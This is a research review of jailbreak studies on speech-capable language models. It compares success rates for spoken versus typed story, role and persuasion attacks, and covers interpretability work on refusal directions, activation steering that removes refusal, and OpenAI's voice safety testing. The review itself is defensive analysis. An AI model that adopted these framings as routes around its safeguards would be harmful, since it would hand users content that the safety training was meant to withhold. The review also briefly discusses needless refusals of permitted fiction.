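In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two output filters and three defensive instructions on 12 models. Feng and colleagues did not test an output filter. Ten models were open, and the other two were the commercial GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attacks included the nested story from *DeepInception* and Zeng and colleagues' persuasion prompts, both read aloud by Google's speech software. The researchers applied the attacks to 246 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

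The table shows results for both output filters and for the instruction that reduced attacks most, which tells the model to examine the audio for signs of harm before acting on it. The last column gives the share of correct answers to 455 spoken general-knowledge multiple-choice questions, which Peng and colleagues used to check whether a defence made the models less useful.

| Defence | Plain request | Nested story | Persuasion, up to 40 attempts | Quiz score |
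|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 21.8% | 90.4% | 40.3% |
| Llama Guard, output filter | 0.4% | 2.5% | 82.1% | 40.2% |
| Azure, output filter | 12.6% | 14.3% | 84.2% | 40.1% |
| AdaShield, instruction | 9.4% | 8.5% | 57.2% | 34.0% |

Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, blocked nearly 90% of the nested-story attacks that had otherwise succeeded. It received only the answer, with a placeholder for the question, so this result is good evidence that output filters can work however the request is framed.

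Persuasion still succeeded 82.1% of the time. With 40 attempts, only one answer had to get past the filter. Some persuasive prompts may also have softened the request, as in Zeng and colleagues' own experiment.

Peng and colleagues recommend output filters because the filters barely changed quiz scores. But a filter is unlikely to block answers to general-knowledge questions, and the researchers don't report how often it refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects. They therefore haven't shown that Llama Guard avoids the problem Feng and colleagues found with the other kinds of defence. Checking finished text also avoids the timing problem of filtering live speech.

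### Typed and spoken versions of the same jailbreak

Peng and colleagues gave every model each request as both text and speech. They conclude that speech is generally more effective. This is true for some framings, but not for stories or roles.

| Framing | Typed | Spoken | Models on which speech did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 17.0% | 21.5% | 10 of 12 |
| Nested story | 36.8% | 21.8% | 4 of 12 |
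| Role | 33.2% | 22.8% | 5 of 12 |
| Sample answers, 3 attempts | 15.6% | 42.3% | 8 of 12 |
| Persuasion, 40 attempts | 86.3% | 90.4% | 11 of 12 |

The role prompt was one template drawn at random from a collection of more than 1,400 older text jailbreaks. An appendix describes the method as Shen and colleagues' voice stories, but this description doesn't match the main text. The "sample answers" method shows the model other harmful questions along with their answers.

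Persuasion comes first in both columns, but it had 40 attempts per request and the story had one. Successful spoken persuasion took 12.7 attempts on average, so the data don't show that a persuasive prompt works better than a story. On average, the spoken story worked about as well as asking outright (21.8% against 21.5%), whereas Yu and colleagues found a large effect for the same kind of story.

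Much of the difference comes from models that are bad at following speech. The table below groups the 12 models by their quiz scores.

| Models | Quiz score | Story, typed | Story, spoken | Role, typed | Role, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT, Spirit LM, SALMONN | Under 10% | 56.5% | 6.1% | 67.5% | 7.4% |
| Six other open models | 27–53% | 36.4% | 24.6% | 26.6% | 24.3% |
| VITA-1.5, GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71–89% | 17.9% | 32.0% | 12.2% | 35.2% |

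The first three models mostly failed to pick the right option, or any option at all, when they heard a question lasting about 19 seconds. A nested story is longer and more complicated, and attack success rates on these models fell sharply when the story was spoken instead of typed. Speech made them safer only because they couldn't follow it. On the three models that understood speech best, the spoken versions worked better than the typed ones. The groups are small, and Gemini accounts for most of the last figure, with 72.4% for the spoken role against 12.2% typed. Still, current voice products are likely to resemble the third group more than the first.

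The success rates remain hard to reconcile with earlier results. Peng and colleagues' nested story succeeded on GPT-4o-Audio for 2.0% of typed requests and 24.8% of spoken ones, while Yu and colleagues found 44.4% and 48.1% on a related GPT-4o model. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, Peng and colleagues found 15.0% and 31.7%, and Yu and colleagues found 86.2% and 84.0%. The two studies used different requests and judges. Peng and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it scored at least four out of five for harmfulness, while Yu and colleagues' rule could count a reply with a single harmful passage. They also noticed that Gemini and SALMONN often replied with just an agreement, such as "Sure". The benchmark stopped there, although a real user could ask the model to continue.

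The choice of voice made little difference to how often plain requests succeeded. Six volunteers recorded all 246 requests, and their average success rate was 21.5%, against 22.1% for the synthetic voice in the same comparison. Changing the accent or gender moved the average by less than three points. Language mattered more, with averages from 6.5% to 18.9% in the nine languages other than English. Translation lowered success overall, but it led some models to comply with requests they refused in English, and Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from 7.3% in English to 27.2% in Portuguese. Repeated attempts benefit from this unevenness, which may explain much of the 45.8% success rate that Feng and colleagues got with 20 voices.

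### How sound enters the model

Peng and colleagues attribute part of the gaps between typed and spoken requests to how each model represents sound. Some models convert speech into a continuous stream of numbers, which they then translate into a form the language model can use. Others cut speech into short pieces and assign each a token from a fixed list, so the language model handles sounds much as it handles words.

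Peng and colleagues compared three models in detail. LLaMA-Omni, which uses a continuous stream, answered 9.6% of plain requests when they were typed and 58.9% when they were spoken, so its safety training evidently didn't carry over to sound. Qwen2-Audio takes in sound in a similar way but answered 6.9% of typed requests and 7.3% of spoken ones. GLM-4-Voice, which uses a token for every 0.08 seconds of speech, answered 18.7% and 19.5%. The researchers conclude that combining tokens with training on mixed text and speech is the most promising route to safer audio models.

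The evidence for this is thin. Qwen2-Audio had an equally small gap without using tokens. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM do use tokens, yet their typed and spoken rates differed by 9 and 29 points, which Peng and colleagues attribute to poor understanding of audio. The figure for GLM-4-Voice is also in doubt, because two other tables in the paper imply that it answered 26.4% of spoken plain requests, not 19.5%. If so, its gap is almost eight points. The comparison does establish that text refusals may or may not carry over to speech in models with the same broad design, depending on how the developers trained them.

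### Whether text jailbreaks survive being spoken

*AudioJailbreak* seems to contradict Peng and colleagues. It tested five text jailbreaks, converted to speech, on three end-to-end models. The average success rate was 9.1%, compared with 42.7% in text. The paper concludes that text jailbreaks almost never transfer to end-to-end models through speech synthesis.

The choice of models and prompts explains the disagreement much better than the scoring does. *AudioJailbreak*'s comparison included no commercial model and no persuasion prompts, which had the highest success rate of the text jailbreaks in *JALMBench*. *AudioJailbreak* also allowed ten attempts per request, while Peng and colleagues allowed one for their nested story and role, so the difference in scoring should have made *AudioJailbreak*'s rates higher, if anything.

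The two studies largely agree where they overlap. Both tested Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT with the nested-story, role and sample-answers methods. For these models and methods, Peng and colleagues' success rates average 45% typed and 12% spoken, close to the overall figures in *AudioJailbreak*. Both studies also found that plain requests generally work better spoken than typed. Their overall averages appear to conflict because they cover different mixtures of prompts and models.

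*AudioJailbreak* attributes the poor transfer to length. Its nested story took 41 seconds to read aloud and its role prompt 56 seconds, but many audio models can take in only 30 seconds. SpeechGPT's limit is 512 tokens, and the story needed about 118 tokens when typed but about 1,175 when spoken. In one example in the paper, Qwen2-Audio answered a sample question from early in the recording and ignored the real request at the end.

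Other results support this explanation. The cascaded system in *AudioJailbreak* converted speech back into compact text, and jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences still worked on it. In *JALMBench*, the sample-answers method succeeded on 30.9% of spoken requests with one example but only 10.6% with three, when the recordings averaged five and a half minutes. Feng and colleagues' role prompts worked on nearly every model. They averaged 25 seconds, so most would have fitted into 30 seconds, and Shen and colleagues' stories took eight seconds.

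Length doesn't fully explain the results. Peng and colleagues found that the spoken story raised the success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 7.3% to 28.9%, whereas *AudioJailbreak* reports that spoken jailbreaks of this kind did worse than plain requests on end-to-end models. The two groups used different speech software, and a faster reading would fit more of the story into the model's limit, but neither group tested this.

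Newer models seem to have less trouble with spoken jailbreaks. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, tested recent end-to-end models and found that text jailbreaks converted to speech worked about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better. They offer a mathematical reason. Developers train these models to represent a spoken sentence internally in much the same way as its typed version. Suppose that δ is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of internal representations, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Then

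|P(unsafe answer to speech) − P(unsafe answer to text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

If δ is 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, so a jailbreak that works 60% of the time in text must work at least 50% of the time in speech. Once δ reaches 2, the bound allows any difference. Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence for jailbreaks that transferred well and found values small enough for the bound to apply.

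The bound is useful only if the model processes the whole prompt. If it processes only 30 seconds of a 56-second recording, its internal representation may differ greatly from that of the full text, in which case the typed success rate is a poor predictor of the spoken one. Chen and colleagues treat a cascade as the extreme case in which δ is zero, but this holds only if the transcript is perfect. The cascade in *AudioJailbreak* gave more harmful answers to plain requests when they were spoken than when they were typed. *AudioJailbreak* attributes this to noise from speech synthesis and recognition.

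Chen and colleagues call close alignment between speech and text a curse because it lets old text jailbreaks work when spoken. Peng and colleagues consider it desirable because the same inequality also limits how much less safe speech can be than text. Without close alignment, speech can be much less safe, as in LLaMA-Omni's jump from 9.6% to 58.9% on plain requests.

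## Studies of what happens inside the models

Success rates measure how often a framing works, but not what it changes inside the model. Researchers with white-box access can look for that change directly, and in text models they have found internal patterns linked to refusing and to playing a character. Some jailbreaks push a model away from its usual assistant character. Others weaken refusal even though the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones internally. Very little of this work has used speech, and none of it seems to have measured how a spoken role affects the model internally.

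### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list often contains thousands of numbers. A single activation rarely has an obvious meaning, so researchers look for patterns across whole lists.

Suppose a model represented each request with only two numbers. Requests to sing, which it refuses, average (4, 5), and requests to name a song, which it answers, average (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 4), an arrow from the typical allowed request to the typical refused one. The arrow's length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

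A new request's score along the arrow is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the arrow's matching number. The average refused request scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the average allowed request scores 1.4. If a user asks for the song as part of a guessing game and the activations become (3, 1), the score is 2.6, much closer to the average for allowed requests.

A low score might only reflect the word "sing". To test whether the direction affects the answer, researchers change the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. If adding (3, 4) to the activations for a request to name a song makes the model refuse, the direction has some influence on refusal.

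They compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

### A direction linked to refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. From these differences, they picked the direction that most effectively controlled refusal in each model. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous.

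Later studies found that refusal involves more than the "single direction" of the title. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions, built from up to five independent directions, in which every direction controlled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals due to a lack of ability or information. But steering along any of these directions produced a similar trade-off between fewer harmful answers and more refusals of harmless requests.

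*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) offers the more useful revision for stories and roles. It reports that activations at the end of a request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations a few tokens later, just before the reply, cluster by whether the model will refuse. The two groupings don't always match. A jailbreak could therefore work by making a request look harmless to the model or by weakening the link between detected harm and refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar split in audio models, which still detected harmful content after further training on harmless recordings but stopped refusing it.

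### The default assistant and other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction linked to roles in the activations of three open text models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had the models play 275 characters, such as a reviewer and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for 1,200 answers per character. A judge model checked how fully the model had taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from the answers that passed.

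They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The main direction was almost the same in all three models, with bards and ghosts toward one end and reviewers and consultants toward the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without a role, lay 3% of the way in from the reviewer end. On the other leading directions, the ordinary answers lay between 27% and 50% of the way in from the edge.

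Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average for ordinary answers minus the average for fully played roles, the same kind of subtraction as in the singing example. Assistant training doesn't seem to create this axis from nothing, since a version of Gemma without that training had nearly the same main directions. When the researchers steered models without assistant training toward the assistant end, the models more often wrote as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants.

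Lu and colleagues had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns to see what moves a model along the axis. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They drifted away when the user talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about the nature of AI, even though the simulated users weren't attempting a jailbreak. The content of the latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, so the position depended more on what the user had just said than on the model's previous position.

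Requests to write in a particular author's voice also made models drift from their assistant character, but general writing help did not. Shen and colleagues' screenplay story used ChatGPT more as a writer's assistant than as a character, and it worked as well as their game. A screenplay may therefore not need to move a model far from its assistant character, though nobody has measured this for their prompts.

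### How role-based jailbreaks behaved

To test jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues drew 1,100 combinations of role and question from Shah and colleagues' collection. The three models gave harmful answers to 65.3–88.5% of them, compared with 0.5–4.5% when asked the questions without a role. As in the original experiment, some of the harm comes from the character's opinions. One example in the paper casts the model as an author who wants women subjugated and asks about the design of social institutions.

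Steering the models toward the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful answers. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave harmless advice. Steering them the other way slightly raised the rate of harmful answers. Position on the axis therefore affects how often the models answer harmfully, but a second experiment suggests that it is only part of the cause. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then asked one of 440 harmful questions in the next turn. The model's position in the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful answers in the second at between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation.

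Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther away, how often they did depended on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

A model can also move back toward the assistant end, as Qwen did in one conversation. When the researchers told it to play a broker of inside information, its position dropped away from that end. Questions about the broker's background moved it farther away, while requests for practical explanations moved it back. Eventually it returned to its normal range and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. If this is typical, it may help explain why Shah and colleagues' personas produced bigoted opinions much more readily than instructions for crime. A request for instructions resembles an assistant's normal work, so it may move the model back toward the character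 that refuses.

### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models from moving too far, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is a vector of length 1 along the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 3, the formula raises a position of 2 to 3 and leaves a position of 5 unchanged. The researchers set τ near the average position of ordinary assistant answers and applied the formula in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

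Harmful answers to the role-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no measured loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. Without capping, the jailbreaks' success rates were 65% or more, so a 60% cut still leaves at least a quarter of the attempts successful.

The four tests also leave some doubt about how much the cap reduces the models' abilities. Lu and colleagues used these same results to pick the best of many settings, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is. None of the tests involved acting or fiction, the skills that a limit on leaving the assistant character seems most likely to damage. In the broker conversation, the capped model still accepted the role, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused. All three models were open and none used reasoning, so it is unknown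 how much the cap would help in a commercial voice product.

### Which part of a role-play prompt weakens refusal

The axis experiments treat a role as a single unit. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied the parts of role-play prompts in four open text models. Their prompts put harmful requests into professional settings, such as historical analysis or military intelligence. Each prompt had three removable parts: a persona with its assignment, a scenario, and a closing set of rules and output instructions. The researchers also wrote a harmless request on the same topic as each harmful one.

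The full prompts cut refusal rates to at most 10.4%, from rates that ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% across models and request sets. Part of that drop may be due to the removal of a short system message, which three of the four models no longer had once the role-play was added. The comparison of the prompts' parts kept the system message constant.

| Part added | Already in the prompt | Rise in harmful compliance |
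|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Closing instructions | 38.4 points |
| Closing instructions | Scenario | 53.7 points |
| Persona | Scenario and closing instructions | 12.4 points |

The persona added the least, although it came last, when many requests had already succeeded and there was less room to improve.

Chowdhury and colleagues then measured how well the activations separated harmful requests from their harmless counterparts. When a jailbreak succeeded on the AdvBench requests, the separation at the request itself kept 75–80% of its normal strength. Just before the reply, it kept only 9–14%, compared with 26–30% when the model refused despite the role-play. The activations evidently still encoded the request's harmfulness, but this had less effect when the answer began. Adding the missing difference back restored refusal for every request under the best settings, though the researchers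 tuned and tested those settings on the same requests.

This counts against the simplest version of the ambiguity explanation, in which a story makes a harmful request look innocent. A subtler version is still possible, because a model could register a request as harmful and still treat the setting as a legitimate reason to answer. The result also means that role-play prompts don't depend entirely on replacing the assistant character, since a scenario and instructions produced most of the effect without a persona. The large effect of the closing instructions fits Wei and colleagues' competing objectives, in which the pressure to follow instructions conflicts with the training to refuse. It doesn't rule out unfamiliar wording as a cause. Testing that would require a control with equally odd instructions unrelated to complying.

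The internal changes were not specific to harm. Reversing the scenario's effect raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma, so a defence built on this direction would also block a lot of harmless fiction.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a role-play prompt adds its own persona direction to the activations, which is further evidence that roles and refusal are partly separate. In one model, strengthening refusal alone left the attack's success rate at 38.0%, and suppressing the persona direction as well lowered it to 17.5%. The persona and refusal directions pointed in partly opposite ways in every non-transformer model, but in similar ways in the transformers, which most chatbots are built on. A single account of how role-play works inside models is therefore unlikely to fit all of them.

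### Whether speech uses the same machinery

All of these role experiments used typed prompts. Their results would be more informative about voice if models used the same internal directions to refuse speech as they do to refuse text. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) found evidence that at least one model does. They tested five audio models, each a text model with a sound component added, on 588 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, all in synthetic speech. They measured how strongly the first token of the reply leaned toward refusal, then removed the harmful-versus-harmless direction at different places.

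In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction from the middle of the text model lowered the refusal score by 7.10, from an average of 6.85. Removing the corresponding direction at the point where sound enters lowered the score by 0.013. A direction calculated from typed requests had 99% as much effect on speech as one calculated from speech. The other four models showed the same contrast between the two places. These results show where the score depends on the direction, but Foo and Lee caution that the results don't locate the computation that produces a refusal.

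The size of the effect is less certain. Only the harmless requests came from templates, so the direction partly reflected phrasing. With more natural harmless requests, the drop in the score shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. The score also predicts behaviour imperfectly. In Qwen2.5-Omni the intervention turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers, but in DeSTA2.5-Audio it turned none, despite a similar fall in the score.

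In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen and colleagues study the same question using jailbreaks. They tested their bound on the gap between typed and spoken jailbreaks with four open end-to-end models and GPT-4o-audio, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench. They typed jailbreaks made by three text methods, then played the same words in synthetic speech. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing its harmful content was.

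Averaged over the five models, Zeng and colleagues' persuasion prompts scored 0.82 typed and 0.70 spoken. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated method, scored 0.87 and 0.61, and ReNeLLM, whose prompts rely on detailed formatting, scored 0.71 and 0.45. Plain requests scored about 0.05 either way. Text weaknesses largely carried over to speech, though all three methods scored lower when spoken. Chen and colleagues also estimated how far the internal representations of speech and text diverge in two models.

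| Model | Jailbreak | Typed | Spoken | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Persuasion | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 0.62 | 0.36 | 3.33 |
| InteractiveOmni | Persuasion | 0.83 | 0.35 | 3.40 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.94 | 0.33 | 3.13 |
| InteractiveOmni | ReNeLLM | 0.68 | 0.21 | 3.37 |

The pattern fits the theory. The same persuasion prompts lost 0.09 on the model that represents speech and text similarly and 0.48 on the one that doesn't. But on Qwen2.5-Omni, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM lost almost the same amount (0.25 and 0.26), even though their divergences differ fifteenfold. This is consistent with the bound, which only limits how large the gap can be and places no limit on it above a divergence of 2. Two models are also too few to show that better matching causes more transfer,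 since the models differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues describe close matching as a sufficient condition for transfer, but not its only cause.

Chen and colleagues tried VoiceJailbreak, Shen and colleagues' spoken-story method, on GPT-4o-audio, which takes in sound directly. The method scored 0.06, barely above the 0.04 for plain spoken requests, while spoken persuasion prompts scored 0.74. The model version dates from June 2025, a year after the stories became public, so OpenAI may have trained against them. Chen and colleagues also scored responses more strictly than Shen and colleagues did. Whatever the reason for the low score, similarity between speech and text doesn't make a spoken story effective if the typed story no longer works.

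### Tone of voice and spoken roles

Foo and Lee used a single synthetic voice, so their experiment couldn't detect an effect of delivery. Chen and colleagues varied tone and speed when they estimated the divergence for persuasion prompts on Qwen2.5-Omni. The divergence could fall below 2 in every case, but a value just under 2 allows almost any difference in behaviour. This is therefore weak evidence that tone doesn't matter.

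Qian and Li, whose panicked recordings drew many harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio, came closest to measuring how delivery affects a model internally. They calculated a refusal direction for that model and measured where recordings fell along it. Neutral speech scored +0.42, fast speech −0.18, a commanding voice −0.24 and panic −0.31. This order roughly matches the success rates, as would be expected if delivery weakens refusal inside the model. But Qian and Li present the analysis as a source of hypotheses. It covers only one model, on which Feng and colleagues found almost no effect of emotion. The same shift could also occur because the speech is unlike anything in the safety training, without the model responding to panic itself.

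*VoxSafeBench* found that leading audio models often failed to act on a safety-relevant cue when it was only audible, even though they could usually identify the cue in a recording when asked about it and responded properly when it appeared in words. Finding a tone of voice in a model's activations would therefore not be enough to show that the tone affects its answers.

Qian and Li measured refusal, and no published study appears to have measured whether a role given by voice moves a model along the Assistant Axis, or whether a warm or theatrical delivery moves it farther than a flat one. Foo and Lee didn't test roles, but they found that the refusal direction calculated from typed requests carried over almost fully to speech in Qwen2.5-Omni, which makes it plausible that a spoken role acts much like a typed one. A researcher could check this fairly easily by calculating the axis from typed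 roles in an open audio model, giving the model the same role as text, in a flat voice and in an expressive voice, and comparing its three positions on the axis.

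## Developers' own tests and reports from products in use

The developer of a commercial voice model can inspect it and identify which safeguard refused a request, which outsiders usually can't do. OpenAI can also test a model with the filters off and study recordings of real conversations. It has published safety results for two generations of ChatGPT's voice mode, in the *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) and the *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026). GPT-4o handled spoken requests about as safely as typed ones, and GPT-Live did better than its predecessor on most topics. Neither card gives a success rate for jailbreaks that use stories, roles or persuasion.

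### What OpenAI's rules allow in fiction

Whether an answer counts as a jailbreak depends on the developer's policy. OpenAI publishes much of its policy, including the *Model Spec* (2025), which contains instructions for how its models should behave. The details below come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI later added principles for users aged 13 to 17, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Its *Model Release Notes* record another update in August 2026 that covers how models should relate to teenagers.

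Every instruction has a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. Rules that OpenAI can vary between products come next, followed by instructions from outside developers and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear.

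Assigning a model a role can change how it talks, but doesn't override rules that outrank the person who assigned the role. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model that it is a library assistant and can output any book in full. When a user asks for the full text of a story about four clever bunnies, the model should decline and offer a summary, because the developer's instruction conflicts with a higher-priority rule about respecting creators' rights.

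In its Model Spec, OpenAI anticipated several of the framings that researchers have tested. A user's message should not change how a model interprets higher-level rules, whether the message orders the model to ignore them, warns that thousands of people will die, makes a clever argument or tries to confuse the model into playing a different persona. The model's own earlier messages should not change its interpretation either, so agreeing to a game should not make it more willing to break a rule in the next turn. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, fell far short of that standard in Meincke and colleagues' first study, where it always complied once it had answered a milder request. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the document as partly a target and does not claim that its models already behave this way.

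The other request in that study, to call the user a jerk, doesn't seem to be forbidden. Under OpenAI's rules, models should avoid gratuitous abuse by default, but a user can explicitly ask for it. In the company's example, a short, balding professor asks for a roast, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. The study came out before this version of the rules, and GPT-4o mini often declined. Still, under these rules, the insult results show persuasion overcoming a needless refusal rather than a jailbreak.

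Intent is harder to handle. A model should refuse to help anyone who indicates an illicit purpose, even with information it would give in another context. When the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume good intentions and comply without questioning the user about it. A story can easily make the purpose unclear, since a novelist and someone using a novel as cover can send identical words. The model should often help both of them with a borderline question, so some of the "successes" in jailbreak experiments may be answers that the policy permits. If the policy forbids the content regardless of purpose, the story should make no difference.

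OpenAI allows the model to write the story without the forbidden part. If a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, the model should write one that isn't graphic. The limits on erotica and extreme gore apply to sounds as well as words, with exceptions for artistic, historical and other suitable contexts. The model can also translate or tidy up a sensitive passage the user supplies, as long as it doesn't add new forbidden content or refine dangerous details.

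Refusing all stories would break these rules, because a model should refuse only when a rule requires it. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also commits itself to users' freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions". A ban would block bedtime stories, radio plays and language practice with an imaginary shopkeeper. Even Feng and colleagues' defensive instruction, which explicitly allowed harmless fiction, led models to refuse nearly half of benign requests. A ban would also not stop persuasion prompts that contain no story.

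### Text tests read aloud to GPT-4o

Before releasing GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI tested whether refusals the model had learned in text carried over to speech. It converted its existing written safety tests to speech with Voice Engine, its own speech synthesiser, and played them to the model. It then ran its usual text classifier on a transcript of each spoken answer.

They did, but OpenAI published two sets of figures for what it describes as the same procedure. A score of 1 is perfect.

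| Where the figures appear | Not unsafe, typed | Not unsafe, spoken | Harmless requests not refused, typed | Harmless requests not refused, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text of the PDF | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Appendix of the PDF | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The main text of the web version repeats the appendix's figures, so the lower ones may be out of date, though OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. In both sets, the rates for speech and text are within two percentage points of each other. The absolute rates are much less certain, since either 7% of spoken answers were unsafe or almost none were, and the refusal rate for benign requests in speech was either 18% or 9%.

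OpenAI doesn't mention using stories or roles in these tests. Yu and colleagues found that a related GPT-4o model answered almost no plain spoken requests, but answered about half of them when they were placed inside a nested story. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on plain requests and still be easy to jailbreak with fiction.

The method also can't show how a speaker's delivery affects the model's response. OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic speech may not represent the intonation, emotion, background noise and overlapping voices of real conversations. Because the classifier scores only the transcript, it misses anything in the answer that isn't a word, such as a sound effect.

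In a separate test, OpenAI tried GPT-4o with three of the company's preset voices and 27 English voices from people in a wide range of countries, and found no difference in when the model refused. OpenAI had trained the model on varied voices to achieve this. The result agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that accent and gender had little effect on average. Like Shen and colleagues' comparison of three voices, the test varied the speaker but not the manner of speaking.

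### What human testers found in GPT-4o

OpenAI also hired more than 100 outside testers to look for failures in GPT-4o, a practice called red teaming. The testers spoke 45 languages between them and worked from early March to late June 2024.

| Phase | Testers | What they tested | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development | Single turn |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards | Single and multiple turns |
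| 3 | 65 | Versions with improved safeguards | Multiple turns |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions in the iPhone app | Multiple turns in real time |

Only the last phase used the app that customers would have. The other three used an internal tool.

The testers did find jailbreaks, and the web version of the card includes a recording, labelled as a jailbreak, in which an early GPT-4o attributes a sensitive trait to a speaker. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse to guess things that a voice can't reveal, such as intelligence, and to hedge about things that it might, such as accent. The share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84%. Similar training on identifying people by voice raised correct refusals from 83% to 98%. It also raised correct answers to permitted requests, such as naming the person behind a famous quotation, from 70% to 83%. Training can therefore improve refusals without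 causing more needless ones, at least on a narrow topic where developers train for both. OpenAI doesn't report how many jailbreak attempts the testers made, how many worked or whether any used a story.

Testers got GPT-4o to state false information simply by telling it to repeat the words aloud, and they also got it to produce conspiracy theories. OpenAI knew its text models had the same weakness, but testers worried that such claims might be more convincing in speech, especially if the user told the model to sound emotional.

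The GPT-4o system card includes a large persuasion study, in which OpenAI measured whether the model's voice could change the political opinions of more than 3,800 people. Conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human. This result has no bearing on whether a person can talk the model out of a refusal.

OpenAI saw "anecdotal evidence" that poor audio, background noise and echoes made GPT-4o less safe, and that interrupting the model while it spoke had a similar effect. Some of the interruptions were accidental, so the weakness didn't depend on an attacker. OpenAI gave no rates and listed the problem among risks whose safeguards were "nascent or still in development". The spoken versions of its written tests would probably have missed the problem, because a speech synthesiser doesn't add background noise or interrupt the model.

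### Filters that affect storytelling

One of the text filters that OpenAI runs on transcripts blocks the answer if the user's words contain erotic or violent language. OpenAI restricts such material because it might be "more evocative or harmful" in speech than in text. Depending on how strict the filter is, it could stop someone from hearing a murder mystery, while a jailbreak story told in mild language might pass. OpenAI doesn't report how often the filter blocked harmless fiction.

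The filter that checks for unapproved voices may get in the way of acting. It exists because GPT-4o occasionally imitated the person talking to it. In one recording, the model shouts "No!" and continues in a voice like the tester's without being asked. In English, the filter caught every case in OpenAI's test, and 96% of its alarms were correct. OpenAI ends the conversation when the filter is triggered, so the other 4% of alarms could cut off users who had done nothing wrong. The card has no separate figure for users who ask for character voices, but the filter did not stop Willison's pelican, which had a thick Russian accent.

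### Synthetic tests of GPT-Live

For GPT-Live, OpenAI built new tests around the ways people use voice. It compared two new models, GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for free users, with the models behind Advanced Voice Mode. One test used synthetic speech, and the other used recordings of real users. These are the scores for the two larger models.

| Topic | Synthetic, Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 | Real users, Advanced Voice Mode | Real users, GPT-Live-1 |
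|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Personal data | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
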